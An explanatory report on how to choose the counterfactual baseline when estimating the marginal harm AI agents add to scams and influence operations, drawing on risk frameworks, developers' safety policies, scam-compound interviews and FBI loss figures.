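# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when estimating marginal risk from AI agents in scams and influence operations

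## What a marginal-risk claim compares

The marginal risk of an AI system is the expected harm in a world with the system minus the expected harm in a world without it. Researchers and AI companies often apply the idea to harms that are older than AI, such as scams and influence operations. An estimate of what AI agents add to these harms has to subtract the fraud and propaganda that would have happened anyway. That amount depends on what the offenders would have done without the agent. They might have carried on with their existing staff, given that staff a chatbot, or built their own agent from a free model. The estimate can easily differ tenfold depending on which of these is assumed.

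### Absolute and marginal risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply: a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million counts as an expected harm of $5 million. Write R for the expected harm in a given world, summed over everything that might happen there. Absolute risk is R for one world, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk needs two worlds:

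marginal risk = R(world with the agent) − R(baseline world)

The baseline, used in the second term, is what would have happened without the agent. This is the same idea as the legal "but-for" test, which Koessler and colleagues borrow to determine whether the harm would have occurred without the model. The formula gives an amount instead of a yes-or-no answer.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction and adds that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data for estimating a total. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar difficulty and compares an AI system with the process it replaces, because the true outcomes are often unavailable for both. This reasoning applies only partly to scams, which are common enough that the lack of past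 cases is less of a problem. Marginal risk is still hard to measure for scams because nobody can observe the world both with and without agents at the same time. Risk with agents has to be forecast until they come into wide use, after which risk without them has to be reconstructed.

### Operators, agents and open-weight models

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent-run operation is a scam or influence operation in which an AI agent plans and carries out the steps over time, while people at most supervise. For example, a romance-baiting scam builds an emotional relationship with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. In an agent-run version,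 the agent would choose whom to write to, keep up the conversation, and decide when to mention the investment.

An unaided operator is a person who runs scams or influence operations with scripts and ordinary software but without generative AI. An assisted operator, also called a scaffolded human operator, uses AI to draft, translate or research, but still decides on and sends each message. An assisted operator differs from an agent in who makes the decisions. Someone who pastes in every sentence from a chatbot is still an assisted operator, and can keep up only a limited number of conversations in a day.

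An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to change what a public believes or does, such as a network of accounts that pose as local voters but are all run by one office. Unaided operators, assisted operators and agents can all run influence operations, as they can scams. The unit of harm is much harder to choose than for scams, where victims lose a countable sum. An analyst of influence operations has to settle for something like the number of people whose beliefs or votes shifted.

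An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds) anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer cannot take back such a release or see what people do with it, and malicious users can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models therefore matter for the baseline, because a company can suspend a scammer's account on its own service but cannot disable a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the misuse risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A large criminal organisation might be able to run one, but a lone fraudster's realistic alternative might be a smaller and weaker model.

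### Three baselines and one invented example

Suppose offenders using agents take $10 million a year from some population. Every figure in this example is invented. The table gives three answers to the question of what the same offenders would have taken otherwise.

| Baseline | What the offenders use instead | Harm in the baseline world | Marginal harm | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
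| Existing capacity | The staff, tools and money they already have, without agents | $8 million | $2 million | 25% |
| Assisted operators | Staff who draft, translate and research with AI | $9 million | $1 million | 11% |
| Open-weight | An agent built on the best open-weight model available | $9.8 million | $0.2 million | 2% |

All three marginal figures are correct. Two people who report $2 million and $200,000 may agree on every fact about the scams but have subtracted the losses under different baselines. The absolute risk is $10 million in every row, so a small marginal figure is not evidence that victims lose little.

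The difference between the $8 million and $9 million rows is what AI tools add when people use them. A freely available agent adds another $800,000, and only the last $200,000 comes from what this particular agent does better than the free one. In practice the rows overlap, because an organisation whose staff already use chatbots has an existing capacity that includes assisted operators. That is one reason a baseline needs a date, and why *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from baselines that include it.

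The estimate of marginal harm depends heavily on substitution, which is an offender's switch to another tool or method when the first is unavailable. The open-weight row assumes that all offenders would switch to the free agent and do almost as well with it. If offenders who account for half the takings lacked the hardware to run it and went back to their existing staff, the baseline would fall to $8.9 million and the marginal harm would rise to $1.1 million, more than five times the figure in the table. The example also assumes that the same people would offend with or without the agent. Newcomers who would have defrauded nobody without it have a baseline of zero, so everything they take counts as marginal.

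Small differences between large totals are also hard to measure. If each total in the open-weight row had an independent standard error of 5%, the difference would be $0.2 million with a standard error of about $0.7 million, which is too imprecise to show that the agent increases losses. Errors that affect both totals alike matter less. If only half of all victims report their losses, both totals and the difference between them halve, but their ratio stays the same. This is a decent reason to estimate both totals by the same method and from the same population.

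Two recent efforts to model AI risk quantitatively use baselines close to the top row. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without large language models, using base rates, past incidents and expert review, and then considers what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for cybercrime, including phishing and business email compromise (a fraud in which the attacker poses as, say, a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment). Its baseline assumes no significant use of AI, and its marginal risk is the change from that baseline when every attacker in the scenario uses AI to the full. Because this figure measures the effect of AI as a whole, it should not be quoted as the contribution of one company's agent, whose users might mostly turn to alternatives if the company shut them out.

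### Amounts and percentages

The last column of the table is the most likely to mislead if someone quotes it alone. Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk stated in absolute terms. They point out that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people than before, the rise in heart attacks would be much worse. This is because heart attacks kill so many people that 5% more is a great many deaths, while 5% more shark deaths may not amount to one person.

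Scams vary in size in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents triple the takings of an obscure fraud from $20,000 to $60,000 a year. That 200% increase costs victims $40,000, while the 2% increase in the open-weight row costs them $200,000.

The ratio is still worth reporting alongside the amount. An experiment in which agents collect 1.25 times as much money as human operators yields a ratio, which an analyst can convert to dollars only by multiplying it by a measured baseline (1.25 times $8 million gives the $10 million above). A high ratio on a small base can also be an early sign of a harm that is about to grow. But the ratio depends on the baseline twice, once in the subtraction and once in the division, so "agents increase fraud by 25%" means very little unless the speaker states the baseline.

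Koessler and colleagues write that for many AI risks, it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose systems.

### The framework of Kapoor and Bommasani

Regulators compared new systems with old ones well before anyone did so for AI. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In AI policy, the idea goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites that paper for the idea and calls marginal risk a central concept in many analyses.

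Foundation models are the large, general models on which developers build other products, and in early 2024 the dispute was over whether companies should publish their weights. Kapoor and colleagues thought that the two sides were talking past each other because each study had examined a different part of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed six steps that a complete analysis of any misuse should contain:

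1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, how it would work, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm happens already, without open models?
3. Existing defences. These include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, what do open models add? If a filter catches phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them, the answer may be very little.
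5. Ease of defence. Defenders can adapt as well, sometimes with the same models, so the analyst has to anticipate how they will respond.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion takes for granted, for instance how fast models will improve or how readily offenders will adopt them.

The baseline consists of existing risk and existing defences. The defences are easier to forget. In the invented example, the $8 million is what offenders take after banks, filters and suspicious relatives have stopped the rest. If those defences stop an agent just as often, an estimate that leaves them out will overstate the risk the agent adds.

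Kapoor and colleagues then used the framework to assess seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (scam emails that appear personal to the recipient) clearly specified the threat as low-skilled offenders who plan the campaign and leave the writing to a language model. It gave examples of successful phishing, but no broader account of how much harm spear phishing was already doing, and little on how well the protections in email services and operating systems work. It also did not analyse whether open models help anyone get past those protections.

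"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examines Musser's 2023 cost model, which showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. The paper objects that Musser left out whether there is demand for more such content, whether the content changes anyone's mind, and how much it costs to distribute. Distribution requires maintaining accounts and evading moderation, which the paper considers likely to cost more than writing. A study of voice-cloning scams did better but made little direct comparison with closed models or other existing tools. The only study to satisfy every step of the paper's risk assessment framework concerned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and its researchers had measured how common such images already were.

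Kapoor and colleagues say the verdict "incomplete" means only that the studies are insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, not that they are wrong. The verdict also does not show that the marginal risk is low. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, but the framework does not always favour openness. When they applied it to two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where attackers had long had good tools, and considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce such images of a specific person.

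The paper covers open models, not agents. Its six steps transfer fairly easily, since Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. Their findings transfer less well. They estimate the risk that open models add, whereas in a question about agents an open model can be the baseline, as the tool an offender would use instead. The studies of spear phishing and disinformation also dealt mainly with the cost of writing text. Kapoor and colleagues wanted several assumptions examined, including whether content was already cheap to produce without AI. If it was, a tool that only writes adds little. An agent that also answers the victim for six weeks replaces a different and probably larger share of the labour, so the gaps they found in 2024 are not evidence for or against added risk from agents.

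## Matching the baseline to the decision and fixing its date

The claim that "agents will make scams worse" is too vague to test. Almost any rise in fraud would seem to confirm it, and someone who disagreed could point to a different kind of scam or a different year. Before choosing a baseline, an analyst has to specify who the offender is, which part of the work the agent takes over, how to count the harm, which defences are in place and what period the claim covers.

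### A testable version of the claim

With invented details, the claim might become:

> On 1 January 2027, a romance-baiting organisation with 200 staff hands all its conversations with people in one country to agents built on a commercial model. During 2027, people in that country lose at least 20% more to the organisation, after refunds and recoveries, than they would have lost that year if it had kept its December 2026 staff and tools. In both cases, banks, dating apps and police respond to the fraud they encounter.

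The size of the organisation matters because one with 200 staff can carry on without agents. A lone fraudster who can keep up ten conversations cannot replace an agent that handles a thousand, so the same agent would add far more to his takings than to the organisation's, at least in percentage terms.

The task matters because conversation is only one part of a scam. Meta's 2026 policy on severe AI risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists seven parts that AI might automate, from choosing victims and grooming them to moving the money. If agents take over only the conversations, another part may limit how much the organisation can make. For example, if its money launderers can move only $9 million a year, an agent that could talk victims out of $12 million would add much less than its skill in conversation suggests.

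The unit of harm can change the answer too. Say the organisation takes $8 million a year from 1,000 victims, or $8,000 each, and agents would let it take $4,000 each from 2,500 victims. Total losses would rise by 25%, to $10 million, and the number of victims by 150%, but the average loss would halve. A bank that refunds victims could reasonably measure the change by total losses, and a charity that counsels them by the number of victims.

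In this comparison, banks and police react to whatever fraud they face, both with and without agents. An analyst could instead hold all defences fixed as they stood in December 2026. That would estimate the damage agents could do before anyone adapts, which is probably larger and is useful for planning the first few months. It would be a poor forecast for a whole year, because banks would notice the fraud and adapt.

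Finally, the claim contains two dates that are easy to confuse. The baseline fixes the organisation's tools as of December 2026, but losses are counted in 2027. If the organisation's takings were already growing by 10% a year, $8 million in 2026 would have become $8.8 million in 2027 without any agents. Takings of $10 million would be 14% higher than that, so the claim of "at least 20%" would be false. An analyst who compared 2027 with 2026 would find a 25% increase and wrongly conclude that the claim was true.

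A claim about an influence operation needs the same details. The offender might be an office that runs 500 accounts, the harm might be the number of voters in one region who change their minds, and the defences would include a platform's attempts to find and delete the accounts.

### Which baseline suits which decision

The baseline for a decision should leave out whatever the decision-maker could remove and keep everything else, because the decision won't change the rest.

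A developer considering a release can withhold only its own model. Open-weight models and competitors' products will still be available, so the developer should ask how much harm its release would add. In the invented example of three baselines, the release added $200,000 of losses a year. Koessler and colleagues also think marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing harm rather than creating a new one with no human offender.

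The same $200,000 figure would badly mislead a lawmaker considering restrictions on all agents, including those built on open-weight models. Restrictions that worked would prevent $1 million of losses if offenders fell back on assisted operators, or $2 million if they fell back on their existing staff. A law that applied only to commercial agents would prevent much less.

A regulator who tracks total harm over several years needs a baseline with a fixed date, such as the tools offenders had in 2021, that is early enough to exclude the technology in dispute. If the baseline includes agents that are already in wide use, the regulator will miss whatever harm they have already added.

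A bank planning its defences needs the expected volume of fraud, which is closer to absolute risk than to marginal risk, because its customers lose the money whether or not the scammer could have succeeded without an agent. The bank should forecast attempts as well as losses, since its staff spend time on scams that fail. If agents quadruple the number of suspicious payments but increase successful fraud by only 25%, the bank needs many more investigators than it would estimate from losses alone.

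To isolate the effect of autonomy, a researcher should compare the agent with an AI-assisted human operator, preferably one who uses the same underlying model. A comparison with unaided staff would mix the effect of autonomy with that of AI assistance. In the same example, agents add $2 million to existing capacity, but half of that comes from AI tools that human operators could also use. Even the other half would include some ordinary technical progress if the human operators had an older model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines in evaluations of AI models need more rigour and transparency. For scams, this would mean stating at least who the operators were, what tools they had and how long they worked.

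Companies sometimes compare a new model with their own previous one, which Williams and colleagues include among the possible baselines. This is a sensible way to decide whether the old model's safeguards are enough for the new one. However, it doesn't measure the total harm from the company's models, because the previous model may already have caused substantial harm.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

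In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming technology from 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

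Increases in risk compound like interest. Suppose ten releases each add 3% to the risk left by the last. Each developer compares its model with what was available the day before and accurately reports a 3% increase. After all ten, the risk is about 34% higher than at the start (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). If victims were losing $8 million a year at first, they would now be losing about $10.75 million. At twelve releases a year, losses would double in about two years.

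A rule that permits any release adding less than 5% would let through ten releases that each add 3% if developers measured each against the latest models. Against a fixed baseline, the second release would already exceed the limit, because 1.03² ≈ 1.061. A developer could also split a large upgrade that would fail the test into several small ones that pass, with the same total increase.

All ten reports are correct, and anyone who had their dollar figures could add up the increases to get the full $2.75 million. But tests of AI models are rarely precise enough for this. If an evaluation can detect only differences of 10% or more, it will probably show no clear increase from any of the ten releases. A regulator who adds up those ten findings will then see no increase.

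*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic. According to the paper, most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against set criteria and a stable baseline, whereas AI developers use several different baselines, some of which move.

The argument for letting the baseline move is that a fixed one becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out both sides in a June 2025 report. It calls the gradual accumulation of risk under a moving baseline "risk creep", and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. But it also warns that a developer who keeps to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful competitors, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

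Scam losses can grow for reasons other than AI, so using past losses as the baseline can overstate AI's effect. If fraud would have grown by 5% a year without any AI, losses would be 28% higher after five years, and a regulator who subtracted the losses of 2021 from those of 2026 would attribute all of that growth to AI. An analyst can reduce this error by comparing actual losses in 2026 with the losses that offenders would have caused that year using the tools of 2021. Estimating the latter takes some guesswork, and it will take more each year as fewer organisations work without AI.

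Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could also report against both baselines, for example "3% more than the best models available last month, and 34% more than the tools of 2023." The first figure would help the company decide about its release, and the second would help a regulator interested in the total.

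### The wording of developers' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities the company tracks for severe harm and the safeguards they require, uses more than one baseline. To qualify, a risk must be "net new", among other criteria, meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that kind of offender or for that cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. The framework gives tools available in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as an example of existing tools. It also uses 2021 tools as the baseline for help with biological and chemical weapons, but compares AI's effect on OpenAI's own research with what its researchers could do in 2024.

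The scale, offender and cost parts of the "net new" test matter a lot for scams. Criminals ran romance-baiting scams before 2021, but one person running 5,000 such conversations for a few hundred dollars might still count as net new. But OpenAI also requires a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few claims about scam agents would meet that condition.

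Under a separate clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. OpenAI therefore uses a pre-AI baseline to decide which risks deserve attention, and may use a post-AI one to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

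These rules may not last much longer, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from one stage of development or deployment to the next.

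Meta used to have a much stricter test. Its *Frontier AI Framework* defined thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The critical threshold, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, required that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this test could never be met by either of two equally capable models, because offenders deprived of one could use the other. Meta replaced the policy in April 2026, as announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new rules, a model reaches the "high" level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and Meta will then deploy it only with sufficient safeguards. Uniquely enabling a scenario is still one way to reach the "critical" level. Two equally capable models can both contribute substantially, so a model can now reach the "high"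 level even if an equally capable one is already available.

Meta also has a scam scenario, which it files under cybersecurity. In it, AI automates operations such as romance-baiting (Meta uses the older term "pig butchering") and phishing, at much lower cost or in much less time than would be feasible without frontier AI. This is a pre-AI baseline, though Meta attaches no year to it. One capability Meta watches for is managing tens of thousands of convincing accounts, with a reach far beyond "current manual or semi-automated operations". That baseline changes over time, because the current operations of 2026 may already use a good deal of AI. A test based on cost can also give a different result from one based on harm, since an organisation might use agents to save on wages without taking more from its victims.

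Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Besides OpenAI and Meta, these were the four listed below with their wording at that time.

| Company and version | Comparison | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | Whether a model has a capability that Microsoft tracks, and at what level |
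| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | How well Google DeepMind must secure its own model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer that passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Whether Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |

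Microsoft's wording comes closest to the open-weight baseline. Because it refers to what is available at the time, the comparison becomes easier to pass whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before safeguards, and considered other developers only when deciding which safeguards to require. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the clause in the table is evidence of how it reasoned in 2025, not of its current rule.

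Most of these policies were written for dangers other than scams and influence operations. The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. Meta includes a scam scenario, but its cybersecurity section has no equivalent for influence operations. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which would apply to some influence operations.

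OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would keep prohibiting the use of its products for political manipulation and keep investigating influence operations. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society did not free OpenAI from its own responsibility. OpenAI gave no estimate of the marginal risk, so the removal is not a finding that AI adds little to influence operations.

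European rules have since brought part of the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers "harmful manipulation". In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Harmful manipulation is also one of four risk categories in the *Safety and Security Framework*, an example policy that the research organisation METR based mainly on the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A later version (METR, 2025) keeps the same categories. An influence operation aimed at a whole electorate fits the harmful manipulation category more easily than a scam that takes $8,000 from one person.

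The Code does not fully specify which baseline to use. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing companies to compare their models with open models when deciding how to secure their own. They find it less clear whether companies may use the same comparison to relax their safety measures.

### Does marginal risk excuse everyone?

Several of these clauses allow a company to take less care because another company already takes less. To many people this sounds like a bad excuse. A bank employee who sells customers' details to scammers is still guilty even if a colleague would have sold them anyway. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

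The excuse is arithmetically strongest where several companies could each cause the harm alone. Suppose four companies each have an independent 70% chance of releasing an agent good enough for scammers, and that scammers will take an extra $5 million a year if at least one such agent exists. The chance of at least one is 99.2%. If one company withdraws, the chance falls to 97.3%, so its marginal contribution is 1.9 percentage points, or about $94,500 a year. The four contributions add up to $378,000, while the expected harm is $4.96 million, so more than 90% of the harm is not attributed to any company.

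This happens because each company is so likely to release such an agent. If each had only a 1% chance, the four marginal contributions would add up to more than 98% of the expected harm, and each company's figure would be a fair measure of its share. Correlation makes the problem worse. The companies use similar methods, and if they all succeeded or failed together, the expected harm would not change if any one of them withdrew.

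Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who inhales asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems reject this argument and hold every mine liable, even though they normally apply the but-for test. Similarly, an AI company could be partly responsible for an outcome that would have happened without it.

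A defender of marginal risk can accept all of this, because $94,500 is still the correct estimate of how much one company would prevent by withdrawing alone. If the company spent $1 million a year on safeguards that prevented only that much, victims would be worse off than if the same money had helped banks stop $3 million of fraud. Some people who work at AI companies would add that they never relied on their marginal risk being small. They think their involvement makes a good outcome more likely, which is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence.

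This defence is weaker when it assumes that the company's choice won't affect what others do. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. One company's withdrawal could also lead others to withdraw. If two of the other three followed, the chance of a suitable agent would fall from 99.2% to 70%, and the withdrawal would prevent about $1.46 million of losses, more than fifteen times the original estimate. The calculation should include these effects, because the baseline is what would happen if the company acted differently. Nobody knows how large they are, and a company that wants to go ahead has a motive to assume they are zero.

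Williams and colleagues call the worst case a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the other developer partly to avoid this, but the promise still allows large cuts in protection. If OpenAI blocked 90% of scam requests and a competitor blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still keep that promise. The main protection would then be OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

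A company would find that condition hard to verify. It would need to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and competitors have reasons to keep both private. It would also need to establish whether offenders know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks do not explain how to find any of this out.

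If the four companies could agree to hold back their agents together, or a government could require it, the individual figures would no longer be relevant. The right baseline for that decision excludes all four agents. Holding them all back would prevent the whole $4.96 million if scammers had no open-weight agent to use instead.

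## Measuring what scam and propaganda organisations can already do

The existing-capacity baseline is what scammers would take without AI agents, using the staff, scripts and money launderers they already have. An analyst can estimate it from the bottom up, by counting organisations and staff and working out what they produce, or from the top down, starting with what victims lose. Both methods are rough, so it helps to use both and check that the estimates are at least of the same order of magnitude. The analyst also needs to identify which stage of the work limits the takings, and to record how much fraud banks, platforms and police already stop.

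### The division of labour in a scam compound

Much of the evidence about how criminal organisations are structured comes from people who worked in them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe, so the sample leans towards those who got out.

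Researchers identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. They also mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by the division's human resources personnel. The scams have three stages, which the researchers call the Hook, the Line and the Sinker. In the Hook, staff message large numbers of strangers to find out who has money and seems receptive. In the Line, they build trust over weeks or months of conversation. In the Sinker, someone persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

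About 261 people, or 87% of the division, worked on the first two stages. The remaining 39 or so extracted the money, laundered it, and handled technology and management.

This division of labour matters because the 261 do the work that an agent could most easily take over. They type scripted conversations from detailed playbooks, and recruits can learn the job without experience. They also hand each victim to a manager once they have won the victim's trust, so an organisation could replace them without changing the later steps. Their 87% share of the staff doesn't measure how much harm an agent would add. If an agent did all their work equally well, with the same number of victims, those victims would lose as much as before. The agent would add harm only if it persuaded people more often, or if the organisation used it to reach more of them.

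Senior specialists handle the last stage of a scam. Insiders described it as short but decisive, and a clumsy specialist can waste weeks of other people's work. The specialist has to improvise, read the victim's emotions and respond to resistance, while colleagues fake the transactions and move the money. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing this even if agents take over the earlier conversations. A realistic agent-run operation in a large organisation might therefore still use a person for the last stage. A lone fraudster has no specialists to hand over to, so he would have to do it himself or leave it to the agent.

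### The price of coerced labour

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Many workers are held in scam compounds under threat of violence. The compounds keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider reported a bill for "breathing seaside air."

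An agent that costs less than a call-centre employee on an ordinary wage may therefore save nothing compared with the person it would actually replace. If so, the organisation has no financial reason to switch unless the agent brings in more money. It might, since an agent got more people to comply with a request than human partners did in a seven-day experiment by the same researchers.

The claim about cost comes from interviews, not financial records. Trafficked workers are unlikely to know what the organisation spends on model access, recruiters and guards, or what managers pay local authorities for protection. The claim may also become outdated, because Gressel and colleagues expect falling model prices and police pressure on the compounds to eventually push organisations towards automation.

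Counting only scam victims' losses leaves out the harm to coerced workers. If agents replaced these workers and fraud stayed the same, the marginal harm to scam victims would be zero, but fewer people might end up in scam compounds. An analyst who cares about both groups has to count the harm to each separately.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, so these organisations' capacity in 2025 already included AI. Estimating what operators can do without AI requires older data.

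### Which stage limits the takings

A large conversation workforce makes it tempting to assume that labour is the limit. Take the invented organisation with 200 staff that makes $8 million a year from 1,000 victims. If it has the same division of labour as the one in Myanmar, 174 people handle its conversations. Each might start 2,300 a year, with one in 400 ending in a payment that averages $8,000:

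174 × 2,300 × 1/400 × $8,000 ≈ $8 million

Suppose the organisation has ten specialists who extract the money, each of whom can deal with 100 victims a year. The present 1,000 victims already keep them fully busy, so an agent that started ten times as many conversations would not raise the takings tenfold to $80 million. More conversations would let them pick richer victims, which might raise the average loss to $10,000 and the takings to $10 million. A limit on how much the launderers can move would shrink the increase further.

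An agent-run organisation could train more specialists or find another money launderer, so a bottleneck that holds for a month may be gone within a year. The baseline organisation could do the same, and an analyst who lets only the agent-run one expand will overstate the agent's effect.

The interviews give some clues about the bottlenecks. Operators drop people who have little money, reply rarely or remain suspicious, because building trust takes a lot of time. This suggests that conversation labour is at least somewhat scarce, although dropping people without money would make sense even if conversation took no labour, since they would still waste the specialists' time. Fake investment platforms are easy to get, and one trafficking victim had heard that a copy cost a little over $200. Profiles on dating sites and social media cost more in total, because operators often set them up with identities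 that cost $70 to $100 each. An agent that needed 1,000 new profiles would add $70,000 to $100,000 in costs, however well it wrote.

Suitable victims may also run short. If several organisations are already messaging the same lonely, well-off people, sending ten times as many messages will not yield ten times as many victims.

### Official figures for losses and staff

Starting the estimate from reported losses avoids guessing how many conversations end in a payment. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and AARP's *New FBI Report* gives the total as $20.9 billion.

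For a baseline, losses by category matter more than total losses. In the FBI's breakdown, investment fraud accounts for $8.6 billion, business email compromise for $3 billion, and confidence and romance fraud for $929 million. Romance-baiting scams are both romance and investment fraud, and the investment total is about nine times the romance total. The investment total includes frauds without romance, while the romance total probably misses many romance-baiting victims who reported investment fraud. Neither figure is a baseline for romance-baiting, but together they give an idea of the range.

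The report also has a section on AI for the first time. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the section covers 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. These figures don't measure the marginal risk of AI, because some of these victims would have lost their money to a human scammer anyway, and other people will have complained without realising that a model wrote the messages.

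All these totals leave out victims who never report, who may be ashamed, think the police can't help, or not yet know that the investment was fake. The Record's *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses* reports that fraud made up 85% of losses and 45% of about a million complaints, or roughly $39,000 per fraud complaint. People who lose $200 are probably less likely to report than people who lose their savings, so the average unreported loss may be much smaller, and multiplying the number of missing victims by $39,000 could overstate the missing losses.

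Reporting rates can also change. If victims reported 10% of losses one year and 12% the next, recorded losses would rise by 20% with no increase in fraud. Reported losses among Americans aged 60 and over rose by about 60% in 2025, to $7.7 billion, according to AARP. Some of that increase could be due to more complete reporting, but the totals alone can't show how much.

Percentage thresholds are hard to use when total losses are uncertain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, aims to provide a baseline for deciding whether governments and companies should act when AI increases cybercrime by, for instance, 10%. Ten per cent of the losses reported to the FBI is about $2 billion. If the true losses were four times as high, the same threshold would allow more than $8 billion in added losses.

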